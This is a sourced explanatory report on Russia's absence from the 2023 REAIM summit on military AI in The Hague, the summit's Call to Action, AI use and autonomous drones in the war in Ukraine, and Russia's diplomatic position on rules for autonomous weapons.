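# Russia's absence from the 2023 REAIM summit on military AI, and the war in Ukraine as its backdrop

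## The Hague summit and the decision not to invite Russia

The organizers of the first intergovernmental summit on military artificial intelligence (AI) did not invite Russia. The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organized the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with South Korea as co-host. It took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, about a week before the first anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Later REAIM summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

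Armed forces use AI to sift surveillance data, help commanders make decisions and find targets, as well as in autonomous weapons. In AI-assisted targeting, software analyses data to find or rank possible targets, and a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Before 2023, governments discussed military AI mostly in terms of autonomous weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Dutch government wanted a meeting on military AI as a whole.

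Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes a two-day meeting with open and closed parts. Companies, academics, campaigners and officials debated in public panels on both days. On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, held a closed roundtable, in which Russia's government did not take part.

### The Call to Action

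REAIM (2023) ended with a Call to Action, a non-binding statement in 25 points. Most of it records shared views. The endorsers accept that they cannot fully foresee how AI will affect warfare, and they promise to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. In one point, they warn that a military may find itself at a disadvantage if it adopts AI too late, and may cause unintended harm if it adopts AI without enough testing.

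The endorsers end by inviting states to write national strategies and principles for military AI, train people and share what they have learned. They ask companies to share good practice, as far as national security and commercial secrecy allow. The text sets no deadline, creates no body to check compliance and does not use the term "autonomous weapon". Reuters quoted Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, asking, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*).

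In the last point, the endorsers invite "all stakeholders worldwide" to join. The wording does not exclude Russia, although Russia did not take part in the roundtable.

### The forum where Russia does have a seat

Governments already had a forum for negotiating about autonomous weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties, including Russia. The CCW restricts particular weapons through separate agreements called protocols. Talks on autonomous weapons ran informally under the CCW between 2013 and 2016 and then moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) from the Moscow think tank PIR Center. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In 2019 the talks produced 11 nonbinding guiding principles.

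The CCW talks have not produced a legally binding treaty or protocol. One obstacle is the consensus rule. Under CCW practice, a decision passes only if no party objects, so Russia, like every other party, can block a new protocol. Russia did not attend the REAIM summit, where there was no treaty text to block.

### From the Koopmans motion to the January letter

The summit goes back to a motion that the member of parliament Koopmans and others put to the Dutch lower house in April 2019. The motion's official title refers to controlling the production, deployment, spread and use of new potential weapons of mass destruction, and does not mention AI. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) instead traced the summit to a 2021 motion on a treaty about autonomous weapons, and Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it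 enough?* traced it to a 2021 letter from parliament. The ministers responsible are a better authority than these press reports, and they cited the April 2019 motion in each of their three letters about the summit from 2022 and 2023.

Planning for the summit began before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war did not prompt it. Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren reported on the summit in a letter of 23 June 2023, which is in *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the file on international security strategy of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. They wrote that a group of countries from all regions had been involved in the preparation for the previous year and a half. That puts the start at about the end of 2021, a couple of months before the invasion.

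The effect is visible in the ministers' letter of 8 July 2022, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022). After a sentence on procedure, the ministers wrote that international security had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and that the Netherlands had to keep investing in its armed forces. In the next paragraph, they said the conference aimed to agree an international agenda on military AI with as broad a group of countries as possible.

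These two passages are hard to reconcile. A group as broad as possible would seem to include Russia, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but the ministers had just presented Russia's conduct as a reason to arm. They did not say how they would resolve this. They reported deeper talks with 17 unnamed countries about the political outcome and wrote nothing about whom they would invite.

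They wrote that the conference was not meant to reach decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, out of respect for talks already under way, including work in NATO and the EU. They did not spell out that Russia would therefore keep its voice and its veto over any CCW rules on these weapons, whatever happened in The Hague. This made it easier to leave Russia out, since the summit would not deprive it of a say in a formal decision. It is unknown whether anyone in the two ministries reasoned that way.

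In September, Hoekstra argued publicly for the summit in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022), saying that without international agreements now, "we will regret it later". On 1 December the ministry opened registration for experts, promising in the Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022) that members of government "from around the world" would attend.

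On 5 October 2022, between those announcements, the ministers debated autonomous weapons with four members of parliament for an hour and a half in committee. The debate was an obvious occasion to ask about Russia's place at the conference, but the verbatim report, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), contains no such question, and neither minister raised the matter.

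Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party pointed out that a country like Russia could refuse any regulation in the CCW, and asked whether the Netherlands should then act outside it. Salima Belhaj of the liberal party D66 wanted a parallel process with willing countries. The members from the two centre-right parties worried instead that the Netherlands and its allies would bind themselves while Russia and China went ahead.

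Hoekstra still favored working through the CCW and the UN. He argued that a ban makes sense only if nearly all countries sign up to it and others can verify their compliance. He also said that his ministry had wondered whether anyone would still care about the subject, given the war, and had concluded that the war was a reason to press on.

His argument about bans is hard to reconcile with a summit that left out a major military power, at least if the summit was meant to lead to rules one day. The ministers' June 2023 letter suggests that they considered the summit broad enough without Russia. They wrote that a broad dialogue was essential for eventually achieving effective international regulation, and that they had met their goal of starting one because more than 50 countries from different regions, including "the two most important players", the United States and China, had endorsed the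 Call to Action.

Hoekstra had promised the committee a letter about the summit by mid-January. The letter, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), is dated 26 January 2023, three weeks before the summit opened. In it, he and Ollongren described the programme in some detail, including a simulation game for master's students, and reported that South Korea had agreed to co-host. They wanted a final declaration and frameworks that as many countries as possible would share. They mentioned Ukraine once, as further proof that the armed forces needed investment, and did not name Russia.

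### Who gave the invasion as the reason

On 9 February 2023, six days before the summit, the news agency AFP reported in *Killer AI?* (2023) that Russia "has not been invited over the invasion of Ukraine". AFP did not attribute this reason to an official. By contrast, it cited Dutch officials as saying that they had invited China as a key player in technology and AI.

Hoekstra briefed a small group of journalists that same day, and AFP quoted him from the briefing. The explanation about Russia may well have come from there, but the article does not make this clear. A week later, Sterling wrote that the organizers did not invite Russia "following its 2022 invasion of Ukraine", which implies that the invasion was the reason but states only that it came first. Just Security confirmed that Russia was not invited, but gave no reason.

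The hosts did not explain the decision in their own documents. In the January letter the ministers did not mention an invitation to Russia, and in the June letter they did not mention Russia at all. In June they promised to keep involving countries that "on the basis of various considerations" had not yet been able to join the Call to Action, but that phrase fits hesitant participants better than a country that was not invited. When the Government of the Netherlands announced the result on 16 February, it spoke of participants from all over the world and did not mention who was absent.

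The claim that Russia received no invitation is therefore well supported. The invasion was very likely the reason, given the timing and the two agency reports, but this inference rests on journalists' wording rather than a statement by a named official. There is no public record of when the decision was made or whether South Korea had a say in it.

Searches in Russian and English turned up no Russian comment on the lack of an invitation, though they were not exhaustive and could have missed a remark at a press briefing. Russia has taken a position on the wider subject, writing in a paper on international talks about military AI that it "attaches great importance" to the matter (Russian Federation, 2026).

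### Who came and who endorsed

Russia's absence stood out because China attended. China, the United States, Britain and France all endorsed the Call to Action, leaving Russia as the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not. At the summit, China's representative, Jian Tan, urged countries to work through the United Nations.

Several governments attended the summit without endorsing its call to action. Israel was one, as Sterling and Ynetnews reported, and India, Brazil and South Africa did the same, according to Just Security. The Philippine delegate called for stronger international rules at the ministerial roundtable, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Calls for More Rules, Human Control at Military AI Summit* (2023), but the Philippines is not among the endorsers either. Failing to endorse was thus fairly common, and Russia's case differs because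 it never had the chance to take part in the roundtable.

The published figures look contradictory at first:

| Source | Countries attending | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, before the summit | around 50 expected | none given |
| DutchNews.nl | some 50 | 60 |
| Sterling | none given | more than 60 |
| Courthouse News | more than 80 | 60 |
| Just Security | 80 at the roundtable | 57 |
| Tweede Kamer, letter of 23 June 2023 | 80 delegations | more than 50 |

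Much of the confusion over the number of countries comes from mixing attendance with endorsement. Eighty governments sent delegations. DutchNews.nl reported 50 attending countries, but that figure matches AFP's forecast and probably comes from it, since a summit with 50 governments could hardly have produced 60 signatures on the spot. Courthouse News reconciles the figures most clearly, reporting that 60 countries announced on the closing day that they were joining and that 20 others that had attended had not signed.

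That leaves the gap between 60 and 57. The official list, which the Government of the Netherlands (2023) dated 16 February, has 57 names, and "more than 50" in the ministers' letter is consistent with it. The web page for the list bears the title Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), and one of the 57 is Palestine. No source explains why the figure announced in the hall was higher. A rounded number, or one given out before the list was final, would account for it. (Headcounts vary too. The ministers counted around 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries, while PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, and the technology site Gizmodo gave 2,500 attendees.)

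Russia is not on the list of states that endorsed the Call to Action, although a widely read online summary of the summit includes it among them, alongside China. The same summary describes Russia as absent from the summit a few lines earlier, so "Russia" is probably a slip for "the United States".

Ukraine is not on the list either. Sterling reported that it did not attend, without giving a reason or saying whether the organizers had invited it. Ukraine joined the process later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists it among the endorsers of that year's summit text.

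## How the war in Ukraine entered the discussion

Neither Russia nor Ukraine attended the summit, so others described the war. The two speakers who stood out in the press coverage were foreign minister Hoekstra and Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence services. Hoekstra spoke about drones, cyberattacks and Russian violations of the law, while Karp spoke about the target-finding software his company was supplying to Ukraine.

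### Two sentences in Hoekstra's speech

Hoekstra (2023) mentioned the war in two sentences of *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*. He first said that the influence of new technology, "including drones and cyberattacks", was already visible in Ukraine. He then said that Russia was violating international humanitarian law "in the most gruesome way". This law, the existing law of armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm.

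He did not connect the two points, accuse Russia of using AI to break the law, or mention that Ukraine was using AI to find targets. Drones and cyberattacks do not necessarily involve AI.

Just before this, he had said that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "has not been unleashed on the battlefield", which might give governments time. He argued that states had agreed to ban dum-dum bullets and chemical weapons only after those weapons had claimed victims, but that they could act first with AI. He treated Ukraine as a reason to hurry, not as a war in which armies were already using AI.

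Hoekstra's statement is hard to reconcile with press reports from the same day. AFP reported in *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023) that armed forces already used AI for reconnaissance, surveillance and analysis, while weapons that pick their own targets were still to come. His statement fits that account if he meant autonomous weapons, but not if he meant AI in general. He did not say which he meant, and he told the audience that they still had to agree on what AI is.

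He also imagined a missile hitting an apartment building, and said AI could locate the survivors or could have intercepted the missile. Many listeners probably thought of Ukraine, but he did not name a place or mention Russia's absence.

### Karp's account of the war

Karp spoke later that day. According to Sterling and van den Berg, he said that before the war military AI had been a matter for "highly erudite" ethical debate, and that it had now become a top concern. He said an army's ability to choose the right technology and use it "will determine what happens on the battlefield". He added that China and Russia completely understood this and that the West needed to realise it.

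Other speakers were less enthusiastic about the technology. *AI and the military* (Capelouto, 2023) quoted Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, who rejected the idea that developers could remove bias from military AI. Wars are full of biases, she said, and the technology can encode them. Tim Sweijs, research director of the Dutch think tank HCSS, said that AI was changing war by entering existing applications rather than through battalions of robots. He worried about a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing a nuclear launch.

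### How AI-assisted targeting works

The Washington Post's *How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine*, from December 2022, describes Palantir's system in some detail. The journalist, David Ignatius, saw the software in Kyiv with Karp's approval, so his account rests partly on a company demonstration. Babel's *Why is there an IT specialist in every Ukrainian army brigade* and Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, fill in some of the steps:

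1. The software gathers data about an area. Commercial satellites supply ordinary photographs, radar images that work through cloud, and thermal images that can reveal artillery fire. Drone footage, social media posts and reports from people on the ground add to these.
2. It combines the data on one digital map.
3. AI models search the data for possible targets, such as a vehicle that has recently moved or fired.
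4. The program suggests which of the available weapons would best hit each target.
5. An officer decides whether to order a strike or pass the position on to commanders in the field.
6. After a strike, analysts assess the damage and feed the result back into the system to improve its predictions.

Ignatius saw a small version of this in Kyiv. Ukraine's NATO partners ran a much larger version, which could handle classified intelligence, from a command post outside the country. They sent the enemy positions it identified to Ukrainian commanders. Ignatius stressed that this was "not an automated battlefield".

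The officer in step 5 makes the decision based on what the first four steps turned up. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) point out that the software treats social media posts as objective data, although the posts reflect what their writers felt and noticed. They also doubt whether officers can judge how well such heavily marketed products work.

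### What was in use by February 2023

People at the time often spoke of "AI in Ukraine" as one thing. It covered several technologies, which differ mainly in who chooses the target:

| Technology | Who or what chooses the target | In Ukraine by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted targeting | Software suggests, a person decides | Documented, extent unclear |
| Facial recognition | Nobody: software matches a face to a name | Documented |
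| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot, who also steers it | Documented |
| Drone with machine vision | A person, after which software steers the drone to the target | Documented for a few imported models |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon's own software | Russian claims, no confirmed case |

Sterling reported at the end of the summit that Ukraine had used facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting. The facial recognition came from the American company Clearview AI. Ukrainian officials told Bergengruen that by early 2024 they had used it to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, partly to link them to alleged war crimes.

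The best account of the war's drones at the time is the Associated Press article *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots*, from January 2023. Ukraine had the American Switchblade 600 and the Polish Warmate, small drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. A person had to choose the target on a live video feed, and the AI then steered the drone into it. Russian officials claimed that their Lancet drone could operate with full autonomy, but had not proved it.

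The news agency knew of no confirmed case in any war of a country using robots that had killed entirely on their own. It asked both defence ministries whether they had used autonomous weapons to attack, and neither answered. Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian officer who worked on drones, said Ukraine's military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons, though this could change.

### How well Karp's claims hold up

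At a company event in California earlier in February 2023, Karp said that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine" (Dastin, 2023). A spokesperson named tanks and artillery as examples of targets. Dastin did not give the number of strikes, so readers cannot check the claim of "most" from the article.

There is some support for Palantir having played a large role. Ignatius thought it nearly certain that Ukrainian forces had received enemy positions from the NATO-run system, which was built on Palantir's software, when they hit Russian command posts or supply depots. But the satellites and the allies' intelligence services supplied the data, so crediting Palantir with the targeting overstates its role. Ukraine also developed its own system, Delta, which Bienvenue and colleagues say most of the Ukrainian military came to use. They mention Karp's claim and add that independent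 verification "remains limited".

Karp was later more modest in a May 2026 interview with Litnarovych (2026, *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive*). He still claimed a "very large role" but said that Ukrainians had built a large part of the targeting system.

Palantir had a commercial interest in the bolder version. It gave Ukraine its software for free, according to Bergengruen, and could then show other customers what the software did in a real war. In the week of the summit, it reported the first profitable quarter in its 20-year history, according to AI Business' *Palantir CEO*.

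At the summit, Karp also said that Russia completely understood the importance of AI but was fighting at a "massive disadvantage" because it lacked algorithmic targeting. These claims are in tension, but both can be true, since an army can understand a technology before it has it. They also help Karp sell his product, because they imply that it wins battles and that the enemy will soon have the same technology.

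The second statement has some later support. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that Russia was still trying to catch up with Ukraine in building a single system for battlefield data. This does not mean that better software decided the war. A year after the summit, Bergengruen described a stalemate fought largely with artillery and tanks, and noted that some observers thought AI had made little difference to it.

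### Tracing the data behind a strike

At the California event, Karp had asked who is responsible if an algorithm produces a military decision and "it goes wrong". In The Hague, he gave a partial answer, saying that companies like his must be able to explain and verify how armies have used their technology.

His example was an AI-assisted decision to strike enemy soldiers close to a school or hospital. He thought the software should record which data sources and feeds went into the decision, so that someone could examine it in detail afterwards. He wanted the law and, more importantly, government procurement rules to require this.

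This proposal was more specific than anything Hoekstra proposed in his speech, and it would help in the case Karp described. A record could show, for instance, that a satellite image was out of date, or that the map marked the school and the officer attacked anyway. People would still have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians was disproportionate. The record would also do little good if only the army and the vendor could read it, and in his reported remarks Karp did not say who else should have access. Such a purchasing rule would presumably suit a company whose software already kept these records.

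### The drones missing from the Call to Action

Sterling reported that human rights experts and academics objected to the Call to Action because it did not address AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" that could kill without human intervention, or the risk that an AI could escalate a conflict. Dorsey, the Utrecht law lecturer, said that the text left states free to develop military AI "in any way they see fit" as long as they could call it responsible.

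The Dutch ministers wanted to leave decisions on autonomous weapons to the CCW, which partly explains this gap. But an AI-guided drone that homes in on a target its operator picked is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, so the CCW talks did not clearly cover it. Such drones were already in combat in Ukraine in February 2023, yet the endorsers said nothing specific about them.

Hoekstra had named drones in Ukraine as a reason to act fast, which makes the omission more striking.

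### How far autonomy has gone since

Fully autonomous drones took longer to arrive than some people expected. In January 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press that he saw great potential for them "in the next six months". In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army was using AI drones at scale.

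Both armies had a strong reason to try machine vision, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. With machine vision, the drone stores an image of the target the pilot has chosen and keeps flying towards it after the link fails. ISW dates Russia's first use of this technique, on the Lancet-3, to the second half of 2023, and Ukraine's first demonstration of its own version to March 2024.

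Early results were poor. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Both armies turned to a simpler fix, controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect.

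Where machine vision worked, it seems to have saved many drones. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher and former adviser to Kyiv, wrote that AI-guided systems often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes this figure, which is an estimate of what the systems can do, not an average across the front. Bondar's report also called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and described human oversight as critical in decisions to attack.

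By then, Russia was apparently testing more advanced drones. ISW cited reports that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six, and that they could detect and select targets without an operator approving the final strike. Ukraine had tried out a "mothership" drone that carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to Fedorov, can find and strike targets by itself.

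#### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had been choosing its own final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out their evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Drones of this type that struck the city had cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but they are available through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

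The investigators think that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it looks for something it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. Because the Russians had not encrypted the computer, the investigators could read the stored images of terrain and the code, which they said showed what kinds of targets the drone would attack. Karp had wanted the law to make roughly this kind of reconstruction possible, but here it depended on an oversight by the attacker.

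The evidence is good, but it comes from one side in the war. The code matters more than the missing antennas, because a drone on a fibre-optic cable also sends no radio signals. The New York Times reporters saw wreckage from two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people. According to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), that drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, so the people who died may not have been near any target it had selected.

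Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, suggests that this may have been Russia's first use of a drone that relied entirely on AI to pick a target and detonate. If the reports ISW cited are right, Russia had started using them at least a year earlier, and this was the first time investigators could tie deaths to such a drone.

Ukraine has moved in the same direction. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that its forces were testing in Russian-annexed Crimea AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

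Karp's picture of a Russia without AI was badly out of date by this point, at least for drones. Dubow argues that Russia lags in the most advanced general AI models but leads in some narrow military uses. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in drones guided by neural networks, according to *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet RT. RT has an interest in publishing such a story, but the admission came from the Ukrainian side.

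#### Numbers that do not measure autonomy

The biggest figures about drones in this war are weak evidence of how much AI is used. Fedorov's statement that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers the whole way (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine's ground robots completed over 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, but the total includes carrying supplies and evacuating people (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). When Ukraine captured a Russian position in 2026 with only drones and ground robots, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) warned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

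Navigation is also confused with target selection. Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. This makes them harder to jam, but it does not mean that they choose what to hit. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a similar method in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

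Nobody has published a sound count of drones that choose their own targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that such drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years. Zelenskyy has warned that change could come sooner, with AI leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

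In November 2026, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported the same kind of Nvidia computer in several types of Russian strike weapon. Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December. She added that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using parts as cheap as a $100 computer. It is unclear whether the drones that hit Kyiv chose their own targets or only navigated on their own.

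## Russia's position on rules for military AI

Russia opposes new binding rules on autonomous weapons and regards the REAIM summits as harmful. Its diplomats have held a similar position since formal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2017, and they maintained it as Russian forces began using AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine. All but one of their early arguments still appear in the main documents.

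### The main documents, 2017 to 2026

Russia submitted a working paper, dated 10 November, for the first meeting of the CCW's expert group in November 2017. The paper, quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, called "the lack of working samples" of autonomous weapons the main problem in the discussion. It added that civilian and military autonomous systems use the same technologies and are hard to tell apart, so the group's work on weapons might restrict useful civilian systems. Defense One reported that Russia would accept no ban, moratorium or regulation. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a campaigner's record of the meeting, reports that Russia was worried about the pace of the talks and wanted to move in "little steps".

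Five months later, in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), Russia explained what it wanted from a definition.

The later documents deal with military AI as a whole. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on the subject, and in 2025 Russia submitted its views, saying it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions or for changes to international law. Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director for arms control at the Russian foreign ministry, repeated this on 27 October 2025 in the First Committee, where the General Assembly debates disarmament (Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). The working paper of June 2026 addresses the same issues in more detail and attacks REAIM by name.

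Russia has dropped its argument that there are no working samples of these weapons. A Russian diplomat in Vienna still cited "the absence of working models for LAWS" in February 2025 (Zhdanova (2025), in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova, Acting Head of the Delegation*), but Russia did not repeat the argument in its 2025 submission or 2026 paper. The argument had always been awkward. Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, told Defense One in 2017 that Russian companies seemed to be racing to build the weapons that their government said did not exist. By early 2023, Russian officials were claiming that the Lancet drone was fully autonomous.

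### Is existing law enough?

Russia holds that international humanitarian law applies in full to weapons with AI and needs no updating. The strongest argument for this view is that the law binds people, whatever weapon they use, so a commander must obey its limits whether a soldier or a program picks the target. Using a weapon that cannot meet those limits is already illegal, and banning one that can might remove a weapon that would have spared civilians. Russia expects AI weapons to make fewer mistakes than human operators, whose judgement suffers from stress and fatigue.

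Vorontsov also pointed to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under this article, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must check whether international law would prohibit its use.

These reviews are a weak safeguard against a state that does not want to be checked. Russia noted in June 2026 that Article 36 does not specify how to conduct a review or oblige a state to share the results. Russia considers this an advantage because it leaves room for national differences, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether Russia reviewed the drones it now uses, or what any review found. The technology also makes reviews less reliable. At the 2017 meeting, the campaign group Mines Action Canada asked how a review could provide assurance about a system that keeps learning afterwards, and Argentina doubted that commanders could understand the programming well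 enough to be criminally liable for what the weapon did.

In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, used evidence from the battlefield to argue that Russia's drones had made compliance with the law worse. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and casualties rose 120 percent from the year before. His best example is the drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The pilot can break off the attack at any moment, which is the kind of control Russia recommends in Geneva, but Russian forces have still used such drones to hunt civilians.

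This is a good reply to the claim that better technology brings better compliance, but a weaker one to the claim that the law is sufficient. Most of these drones had human pilots, so the casualty figures are weak evidence of how weapons that choose their own targets would perform. If soldiers are breaking the existing law on purpose, Russia can answer that they should obey it, which is what Russia means by "good-faith" implementation. But Russia's whole case then depends on good faith, which its conduct in Ukraine gives other states little reason to assume.

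Russia denies the accusations. Zhdanova called them unfounded or based on "fabricated pseudo-evidence" and accused Ukraine of deliberately killing civilians with drones, whose operators "can see the targets clearly on high-resolution monitors". In both sides' accounts, civilians were harmed even though human operators were in control and could see the targets clearly.

### The missing definition

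States have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and Russia considers it premature to discuss bans before they do. Many proposals define these weapons by their ability to select and attack targets. Russia objected in 2018 that this definition would cover highly automated systems already in service. This is a real problem because some air defences fire at incoming missiles by themselves, since nobody could react in time, and few governments would give them up. A treaty with a careless definition could prohibit these systems or discourage the states that own them from joining.

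Russia's requirements for a definition are hard to meet. It wants the definition to describe types of weapons, cover future developments, avoid relying on functions alone, leave peaceful research unrestricted, and make sense to scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. Under the consensus rule, Russia can block any draft that it decides does not meet these requirements.

In the 2018 paper, Russia opposed any discussion of drones in the talks on autonomous weapons. It also quoted its defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system as unmanned equipment "that is not a munition". A drone that explodes on its target is arguably a munition. If so, the definition would exclude the Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike, even if it chose its own target.

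Egypt and Algeria had already answered the general argument in 2017, according to Acheson. Egypt pointed out that states had begun work on banning blinding laser weapons without first agreeing on a definition. Algeria added that the ban had not harmed the civilian laser industry. The laser ban shows that negotiators can settle a definition while they negotiate, although a laser built to blind people is much easier to recognise than software that selects targets.

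ThePrint reported that by March 2026 the draft text at the Geneva talks dealt with systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* counted 46 countries in November 2025 that thought the text was already good enough to start negotiations.

### Human control, as each state sees fit

Russia agrees that humans must keep control over weapons, but it wants each state to choose how. It rejects international standards such as "meaningful human control" as political terms with no basis in law.

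There is a case for varying the standard of human control. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while an officer planning a strike in a city may have hours. A single standard would probably be too strict for the crew or too loose for the officer. The United States made a similar argument in 2017, that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon.

In its 2025 submission, the Russian Federation listed ways of exercising control over weapons. Some would fit easily into a treaty, such as limits on the types of target and on how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates. Others, such as testing, operator training, supervision of the factory and even the disposal of parts, count as control only in a very broad sense. An army could satisfy several of these and still deploy a weapon that nobody can stop.

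Russia wrote that operators or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia seem to fall short of this, since they had no antennas and presumably could not receive an order to stop. Because there is no international standard, other states can hold Russia to little except its own description of what it does.

The June 2026 paper is inconsistent about reliability. In it, Russia rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective notions that only complicate the talks, yet lists greater reliability among the means of human control and the benefits of military AI. Perhaps Russia accepts reliability as an engineering goal and objects only to making it a legal test. The objection to traceability matters more in practice. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its result, which is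 roughly what Karp wanted the law to require.

### Which forum, and why REAIM is the wrong one

Russia calls the CCW expert group the "optimal" place to discuss military AI. The group includes the main states that develop these weapons, and Russia says it balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. A treaty that those states did not join would mostly bind countries without such weapons. Hoekstra had made much the same point to the Dutch parliament.

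Russia therefore opposes parallel talks. When it voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2024, it accused the sponsors of trying to start a second set of talks in New York, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). It is willing to discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body open to all UN members, but only those aspects that other forums do not cover. Because Russia also insists that the expert group's work extends well beyond autonomous weapons, this would leave the Commission with little to discuss.

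Russia wrote in June 2026 that summits such as REAIM are "of destructive nature". It believes their purpose is to draw up standards "within a narrow circle" and then impose them on others as "ready-made solutions". In 2025, Vorontsov had spoken of arrangements agreed "behind closed doors" and of "biased" reports from expert bodies. Zhdanova made a similar complaint about a declaration on human control over AI weapons from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, calling it divisive.

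Russia also dislikes the word "responsible". It asks who decides whether a state uses AI responsibly, and by what criteria. It suspects that the leading countries would write rules that restrict "undesirable" countries but not themselves.

Part of Russia's position is fair. The Call to Action does not define responsible use in a way that a court or an inspector could apply. Non-binding standards can also become expectations for countries that had no part in writing them.

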